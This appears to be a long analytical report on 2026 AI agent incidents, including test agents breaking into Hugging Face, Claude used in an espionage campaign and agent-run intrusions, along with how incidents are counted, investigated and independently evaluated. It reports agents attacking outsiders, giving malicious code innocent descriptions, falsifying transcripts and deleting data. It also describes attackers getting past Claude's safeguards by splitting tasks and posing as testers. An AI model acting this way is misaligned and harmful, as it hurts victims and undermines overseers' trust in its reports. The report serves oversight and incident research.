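The remaining uncertainty matters more when many agents are launched. After 3,000 clean runs, a laboratory still cannot exclude a misbehavior rate of one in 1,000, which would mean about 20 misbehaving agents in a launch of 20,000. In July, a discovery by one agent was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

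### What a series adds

By September 2026, the July intrusion was one of several such incidents. AISI and Anthropic had reported their own, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite further cases involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

A series of incidents is most useful for ruling out explanations that fit only one case. OpenAI's unusually persistent prototype or the flaw in its package server could explain what happened in July, but neither explains why Mythos 5 attacked strangers from AISI's systems, where the internet was open by design. The cases differ in developer, model, victim and route to the internet, so whatever they have in common is more likely to be the cause.

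The incidents happened under similar conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in both its own incidents and AISI's were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, as OpenAI's were. All these models were also working on hacking challenges. The incidents therefore strengthen the conclusion that capable models may attack outsiders in such tests, but add little evidence about models used in an office.

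Some of the cases also share a single fault. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed two more incidents in tests run by outside partners. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one at Irregular, where a misconfiguration had exposed the internet, a fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. This closely resembles what happened with Opus 4.7 at the same partner. The two cases may therefore be one mistake counted twice when estimating how often test environments leak, but they are still two fairly well-matched observations for comparing how models from different developers react to a leak.

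*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), raises the question of whether the leading laboratories have crossed a shared capability threshold. The events go back to April, although they were all disclosed within about three weeks. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. AISI's case is better evidence for a threshold, since an ordinary security alert brought it to light. Without a comparable search of older tests, nobody can say how sudden the change was.

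Researchers can also learn more from one incident by running it again. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted AISI's most serious run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They edited the model's notes in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. By the rule of three, its true chance of stopping was at most about 12 per cent. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The attack was therefore not a fluke once the model had reached that point, but the experiment does not measure how often a run gets that far.

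ROGUE-AI's rates have the same limit, because they cover only agents that have already met a hazard. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the situation, current models wiped the data in about half of their runs, but in none of 15 runs with a separate test database. Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent when the researchers had removed the hazard. To predict how many databases agents will delete next year, one would also need to know how often agents work with badly set-up databases.

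### Counts and who is looking

The total in an incident database is the rate at which the systems misbehave multiplied by three factors that aren't properties of the model: how much people use the systems, how often somebody notices the misbehavior, and how often that person reports it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 of them from its own evaluations, choosing those it thought most interesting from more than 100 successful cheating attempts. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic has seven times as many public cases as OpenAI, and other developers have none, mostly because Anthropic describes individual incidents in its reports.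 The counts therefore don't show whose models misbehave more often. In September, Anthropic announced plans to publish more of what it learns about its models' behaviour, which will raise its count even if the models don't change.

Selection affects METR's more reassuring findings too. None of the 44 cases involved an agent that effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, but an agent that had done either would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

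The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with British government funding, publishes monthly totals. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 incidents for July, nearly double June's figure. The category is broad and includes systems that lied or ignored instructions. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory relies on people posting about incidents on X, and that most posters this year were software developers. It also reports that the 2026 total of more than 1,600 is probably an undercount.

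The Hugging Face story also made people watch for this kind of thing in July, but publicity probably couldn't explain the whole rise. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, so if nothing else had changed, people would have had to post about three times as often for the rest of the month to double the total. Daily figures would help settle this, because a rise that began before the 16th can't be due to the announcement.

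ROGUE-AI's catalogue has also grown, from 63 eligible incidents in all of 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Almost all of the increase came from incidents with no attacker, which rose from 13 to 77. Part of this must reflect the spread of agents, but the catalogue doesn't measure how much they are used, so it can't show how often incidents happen per use. ROGUE-AI checked the reports of 253 incidents and found that 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model, and two conflicted with their own sources. In one of those two, according to a news headline, an AI agent had wiped a completed series of a Swedish TV programme, but the broadcaster investigated and found that people had made the mistake.

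The catalogue also shows how much the mix of recorded cases depends on how they were found. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 76 were prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. A company that set its priorities by the demonstrations would be guarding against a rare cause of reported harm. But reports from real use are also biased, because they leave out harm that nobody notices. Owners tend to notice lost data, the most common harm in these reports, but they might never notice that a hidden instruction had made an agent copy a file.

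## Do deliberate attacks show the same capabilities?

Defenders mostly face deliberate attackers, whereas nobody intended the July agents to attack Hugging Face. McKerchar called that breach more of a story about containment than about attackers. Still, if accidents during testing reflect what current models can do, people who attack on purpose should be getting similar results. Having to use public models and get around their safeguards, as they usually do, should limit them, but they can choose weak victims and step in when the model makes a mistake.

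### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, ten months before the July intrusion, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and labelled the group GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of confirmed intrusions.

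The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to separate instances of Claude. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, so each task looked harmless on its own. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs that professional testers also use.

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

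It is not clear what the 80 to 90 per cent is a percentage of. Measured by time, the operator's share in that example could be anything from 1 to 14 per cent. Anthropic cites the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but a model that makes several requests a second will make most of the requests, whatever they achieve. The operator's approval takes only minutes, but the attack could not go ahead without it.

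The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI, and he called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic's report described the campaign less carefully, as the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

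Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In July 2026, no person was checking the agents' results, and the agents still gained access. Either the models had become more reliable, or hundreds of copies could succeed despite following some false leads.

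### What the critics wanted to see

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or files that let other organisations check whether the same attackers had accessed their systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the American government's cybersecurity agency and its partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese campaigns.

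Jen Easterly, who used to run that agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the output was. Her questions matter more than Beaumont's for judging capability, because indicators would help a victim confirm a break-in but might not show whether Claude or a person had made the decisions. The best evidence of who made them is the record of Claude's sessions, which Anthropic has.

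Others doubted the whole presentation. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls it "a marketing stunt". The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asks why the models give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that Claude did. It doesn't mean that Claude did 90 per cent of its tasks well, and Anthropic's account of the invented findings suggests that it didn't.

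Murray thinks this unreliability may explain why the group got into so few of its targets. That is plausible, but the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often similar groups succeed when they work by hand. Some readers missed the low rate. CyberScoop's article, for example, opens by describing at least 30 breached organisations, but 30 was the number of targets.

Later evidence supports the method better than it supports this particular case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, though this is a second report from the same source. One of the new cases involved a Russian-speaking espionage group, and Microsoft had separately described in July how the group stole data and delivered malware. Microsoft's account helps confirm that the operation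 took place, but not necessarily how much of it AI carried out.

### Two weeks of work in ten hours

Unit 42, the team at the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates break-ins, provides evidence from the victim's side. Its report *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack on a company in which a person set the objectives and made the important decisions while AI agents did the technical work. In less than ten hours, the agents mapped the company's internal network, searched its code for passwords, gained control of its root credentials and took over its cloud AI services.

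The attacker told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that AI models had done the work. An extortionist has reason to sound dangerous, so the technical traces are better evidence. Unit 42 found signs of parallel calls to several models, notes used to pass information between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. These traces make it very likely that models took part, but they can't show how much the attacker had to correct the models.

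The attack resembles the one on Hugging Face. In both, the agents used credentials they found along the way to reach more important systems within hours. They also tried to alter the victim's code in both cases and failed. At the company Unit 42 investigated, rules that blocked unreviewed code changes stopped the attempt. One difference is that this attacker needed no new zero-day.

Unit 42 says that human teams would normally have needed about two weeks, but does not explain how it arrived at that figure. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) attributes the estimate to Palo Alto Networks. The agents would be about 34 times as fast if the two weeks are counted around the clock (336 hours), or 8 times as fast if they are ordinary working weeks (80 hours). Unit 42 also compares the attack to the work of "multiple red teams" (groups hired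 to test a company's security by attacking it). If that meant ten people for two working weeks, the agents replaced 800 hours of labour. The ten hours presumably don't include the time the attacker spent setting up the agents.

A proper comparison would have human teams attack a copy of the same network. AISI's figure of 20 hours for a human expert on The Last Ones is also an estimate, but AISI could check it by timing people on the range. The ten hours the attack took are more useful to a defender than the two weeks estimated for a human team, because a company that takes a day to act on an alert would have been too late.

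### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, deliberately broke into Anthropic using AI agents, then reported the break-in to the company. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses, and in less than 12 hours they reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. An unnamed Trump administration official took the break-in as a warning that Chinese hackers might soon be able to do the same.

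Anthropic confirmed the access but said it covered only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the agents the same day. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), Anthropic added that the agents had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had exaggerated what the break-in meant for national security. The intrusion did expose some customers' contact and account details, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

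The two sides have opposite interests in how serious the incident looks, so their agreement on the central fact is unusual and valuable. They disagree mainly about the consequences. Losing salary records is much less serious than losing a model's weights, but getting in through a supplier's software is still an intrusion, and one that criminals also use. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

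Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and went through the supplier's. Both timings could be right if the 12 hours covers only the route that worked. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the failed attempt is more informative than the successful one, because it would be a rare public example of capable agents, directed by people who wanted them to succeed, failing against a company with good reason to defend itself well. However, Anthropic is the only source for the failed attempt, and it is unclear how hard Cathedral tried.

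### Which of the July abilities recur?

Anthropic's September report describes cases involving several kinds of attacker between December 2025 and August 2026, which makes it useful for comparison. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they indicate the upper end of what it saw.

Finding unknown flaws is one ability that recurs in deliberate attacks. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude study security products and network equipment around the clock. In one month, a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

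Deliberate attacks have been similarly fast. Attackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider, and in about 34 hours collected login tokens for more than 40 companies. Anthropic says agents did nearly all of that work.

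Agents also worked in groups, but the attackers arranged this. In the Chinese-speaking group's operation, a lead agent divided the work among many others, and a shared record let them resume where they had stopped. The July agents had to invent something similar themselves on a package server. The deliberate cases therefore support the idea that cooperation helps an attack, but they provide no evidence that models will start cooperating unprompted.

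The deliberate attacks show more stealth than the July incident, in which the agents had little reason to hide from Hugging Face's security team. The Russian-speaking espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and revise the malware if so. McKerchar doubts that models will find stealth easy and argues that nothing rewards them for it. His doubt may still hold for an agent moving through a live network, but his argument doesn't apply when an attacker sets up a reward for stealth.

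According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic found that people often oversaw these operations while AI did the hands-on work. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. None of these cases confirms what was most surprising in July, that no person chose the victim.

Anthropic's cases generalise in a way that the evidence from July does not. The attackers used ordinary Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and Anthropic found no cyber attacks run on its stronger Fable or Mythos models. That attackers succeeded with weaker models and some safeguards suggests that stronger models without safeguards would do at least as well. The inference is imperfect because skilled people directed some of the attacks and all the attackers could choose their victims.

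### What collections add

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google, was an early attempt to find out what most attackers use AI for, which a few striking cases can't show. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in attacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, and reduced them to seven typical attack sequences. They then looked for the stages that took attackers the most effort, where AI would make the biggest difference, and used the result to decide which abilities to test. The instances predate the agent-run campaigns, so they are now mainly useful as a baseline.

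A newer collection, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It maps each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Hiding from or weakening defences (all techniques) | 84.4% |
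| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

The last row is the most relevant to the July incident. Only 54 accounts used AI to move through a victim's network, which the agents at Hugging Face did throughout the main attack. Most attackers used AI to prepare their attacks. In Anthropic's September report, AI directly ran most of the operations. That report gives a very different impression partly because it covers later dates and partly because Anthropic selected notable cases.

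GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, more than the collection's median of 16, but several accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as low-risk used at least as many. GTG-1002 stood out because its framework joined the techniques into a whole attack. This supports Beaumont's point that the individual methods were ordinary, and explains why the campaign could still matter.

Guru and colleagues also report a trend. They gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. With 832 accounts, chance is a poor explanation for so large a rise, but they acknowledge that better detection might explain it. The score, which they devised themselves, adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. They call lateral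 movement, the technique in the table's last row, the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, but their scoring already weights it heavily, so the finding is partly circular.

More accounts would not fill the gaps in the sample, because Anthropic can ban only the accounts it catches, and Guru and colleagues included only those with enough recorded detail. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model when they had private ones, and suspected that GTG-1002 wanted the publicity. If she is right, attackers who care more about secrecy are using models that Anthropic cannot observe. The 832 accounts can show how the attackers Anthropic caught divided their effort, but not how many AI-assisted attacks happen worldwide or what share of them succeed.

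### Capability, intent, cost and opportunity

An attack requires a good enough model and someone who wants to carry it out, can afford it and has a way in. The July intrusion used a great deal of OpenAI's computation, but price may deter criminals less than this suggests, because some attackers in Anthropic's September report ran AI models at their victims' expense. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen access keys to AI services. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's keys once they were inside its systems.

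Access to the best models is a firmer limit on attackers. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt failed. The attacker evidently thought a stronger model was worth the effort, so the lack of similar attacks with such models may reflect limited access more than limited capability.

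Intent affects the record in the same way. The group with the two undergraduates had its agents scout government networks in several regions, but focused its hands-on intrusions on victims in China. The locations of those intrusions alone would therefore understate the group's reach.

The scare over PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, is a useful check on predictions that infer harm directly from capability. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before site owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access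 to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

By 26 October, attackers had exploited the flaws on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Attackers were probably limited by opportunity in those five days, since owners were patching their sites or taking them out of reach, although they may also have needed more time. The absence of mass attacks is therefore weak evidence that AI could not have helped with them. It is also no evidence against a few quiet break-ins, which a spy would prefer and a site's owner might not discover for months.

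## Can outsiders check an incident report?

Outsiders with the right model, harness and budget can check a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark, but they have to check an incident report some other way. Nobody can rerun the July intrusion, for example, because Hugging Face has closed the flaws, OpenAI has withdrawn the main model, and 700 agents that influenced one another would probably not do the same thing twice.

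### What takes the place of a rerun

The best substitute is a second record kept by someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about some fact. If their records are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and even then they will seldom make the same mistake. If the second company based its account on the first one's records, its agreement adds little, and the chance of error stays near 10 per cent.

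By this standard, the evidence for who carried out the July attack is stronger than the evidence for why, because it comes from the records of two separate networks. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were interested in the scorer, but both relied on OpenAI's transcripts. METR could notice if OpenAI had misread the transcripts, but it was less able to notice if something was missing.

Outsiders can also check a report only if the records survive. Hugging Face saved the logs from the attackers' outside base during the intrusion, but OpenAI had already wiped an earlier set of the agents' messages when it replaced the package server on 4 July.

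OpenAI's withdrawal of the research prototype was a reasonable security measure, but it ruled out even an approximate rerun. AISI, by contrast, could restart its own worst run because it still had access to Mythos 5.

Much of the remaining evidence is private, and outsiders can check it only if the company lets somebody in.

### Six days at OpenAI

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. METR expected this to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower first inquiry could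 give the public basic facts sooner.

METR published the proposal on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, for an inquiry of the narrower kind. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had seven agreed questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
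- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour (OpenAI added this one)

OpenAI also set the start and end dates. It told METR that a model first gained administrator rights over the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

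| What METR's proposal asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |
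| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None, for the same reason |

Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will contain mostly agents that took part, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many held back. METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back in mid-August to read the 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board.

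METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report after the return visits. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR might well have published that mistake.

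### The weaknesses METR reported

METR relied on agents to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

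A subtler failure was that a Sol agent, summarising the code change proposed at Hugging Face, did not make clear that the proposing agent had been deceptive. That agent had used stolen credentials and given a malicious change an innocent description. When METR had a second Sol agent review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

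METR saw no sign that either agent was lying, but could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it at some point. A second Sol agent is also a weak check on the first, since copies of a model tend to make the same errors. A model from another developer would have been a better check, even if it had checked only a small sample.

The records themselves were imperfect too, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

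OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. It removed some quantities and some details of how the prototype was trained and used. It also limited METR's public report to thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

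Outsiders still cannot determine how many agents OpenAI launched. METR reported tens of thousands, but its president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that there were about 10,000, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). By that count, the attackers would be 7 per cent of the total.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. These changes are harder for readers to allow for than redactions, because nothing in the text marks them. METR's findings informed OpenAI's own report, published the same day, 26 August, but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

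### Should it look more like an air-accident investigation?

Critics of the investigation mostly praised the researchers but objected to its terms. The dates OpenAI set excluded the origin of the behaviour in May and the worst of what the agents later did to OpenAI itself. The investigation's seven questions also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

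Some critics argued that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and would decide whether to invite METR back. One thought METR should have withdrawn publicly if it could not examine how the agents' cooperation began.

Another critic wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air accidents. The board decides what to investigate, can compel companies to produce evidence, and writes its own conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts but do not control the report. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which reduces the legal risk of cooperating. An AI developer has no such protection when it gives METR access. Giving investigators these powers would require legislation. The critic also suggested making investigations compulsory for incidents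 above a set level of severity.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. Hawley later said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to testify. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures with regulation in mind. A committee can demand documents that a company would not volunteer, but senators are less well equipped than METR to interpret a thousand transcripts.

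METR says in a footnote that it accepted the terms because its work depends on good relations with AI companies and it wants to make them less reluctant to share information about incidents. The investigators knew their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders next time, and METR admits that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims, and it praises OpenAI for involving researchers early and answering their requests for more data.

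This seems a good enough reason as long as access is voluntary. If METR had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. The admission does suggest that METR may have described OpenAI somewhat more kindly than it otherwise would have. It is less reason to doubt the counts of agents and messages, which METR could not have softened without misstating them.

### Who gains from a large or a small incident?

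METR isn't the only party with something to lose. Everyone who reports an incident has reasons to exaggerate it and reasons to play it down:

| Who reports | Reasons to make it look large | Reasons to make it look small |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | A formidable attacker excuses weak defences | Customers may leave, or sue over lost data |
| Developer | The incident advertises what the model can do | Lawsuits, regulation, and restrictions under its own safety policy |
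| Security vendor | Worried companies buy protection | A break-in at a customer may reflect badly on its products |
| Government tester | A serious threat justifies its budget and powers | Its own test may have caused the harm, and it needs developers' cooperation |
| Outside investigator | A serious incident shows that investigations are necessary | The company may not invite it back |

These reasons usually apply to different claims, so a reader has to weigh each claim separately, as with OpenAI's admission. A victim, for example, may want to exaggerate the attacker's skill and understate the losses. AISI's statement that some of its prompts were faulty is easy to believe, because a testing institute gains nothing by saying so.

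Security vendors do not always exaggerate. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, told the Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker towards the utility's operational network and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette's account is more credible because it credits a free precaution rather than an expensive product like those his company sells. He also said that many smaller American utilities cannot monitor their networks properly, a claim that could help Dragos sell its products.

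Legal risk gives developers more reason to downplay incidents. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the July intrusion under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". At the hearing the next day, Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause.

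Liability may make developers more careful, but it could also make them less willing to disclose incidents, especially when the victim hasn't noticed, as with two of the organisations that Claude models broke into. Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim was already worried that many incidents never become public. A duty to report would reduce that problem, provided the developer knows about the incident.

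### Evaluators inside the companies

METR arrived at OpenAI 18 days after the main break-in. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but its point is sound, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype and a test before release would not have covered it.

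Anthropic went first, on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. It was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings. It can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

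Two METR documents from that autumn show what difference deeper access makes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they could not check its description of Anthropic's models against the underlying records.

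METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal evidence, but addressed a different question, which was how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public got a conclusion from better-informed people, but less of the evidence needed to check it. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because a company has nothing to redact if the evaluator sees nothing confidential.

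Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of them. The objection about authority is more serious. METR could hire more people or keep staff with close ties off a case, but unlike a bank supervisor, it cannot stay if the company wants it to leave.

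OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

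Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

Apollo's pilot covers a problem close to the one in July, when agents misbehaved during an internal evaluation. A team already on site might have recognised the importance of the agents' notes in May, or at least asked why staff let the run continue in June. But both pilots are short, and an incident could easily happen after the assessors have left. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because METR's candour about its own limits allowed outsiders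 to judge its August report.

According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In July, METR had the expertise and a good deal of access, but it could not test whether the same model would attack again because it did not have the prototype.

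## What can defenders use from an incident, and what do they still need tests for?

Security staff began acting on the July intrusion before METR had started its investigation. On 23 July, six days before METR's researchers arrived at OpenAI, Hugging Face's response team described the attack to nearly 700 chief security officers at a meeting organised by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The Alliance published recommendations four days later. The public did not yet know that hundreds of agents had taken part, and the motive most people accepted was probably wrong. Neither point affected the advice, which dealt with credentials, alarms and procedures. A benchmark score gives defenders almost no information about these, because it measures only what a model did to a target that nobody was defending.

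### Assumptions that failed

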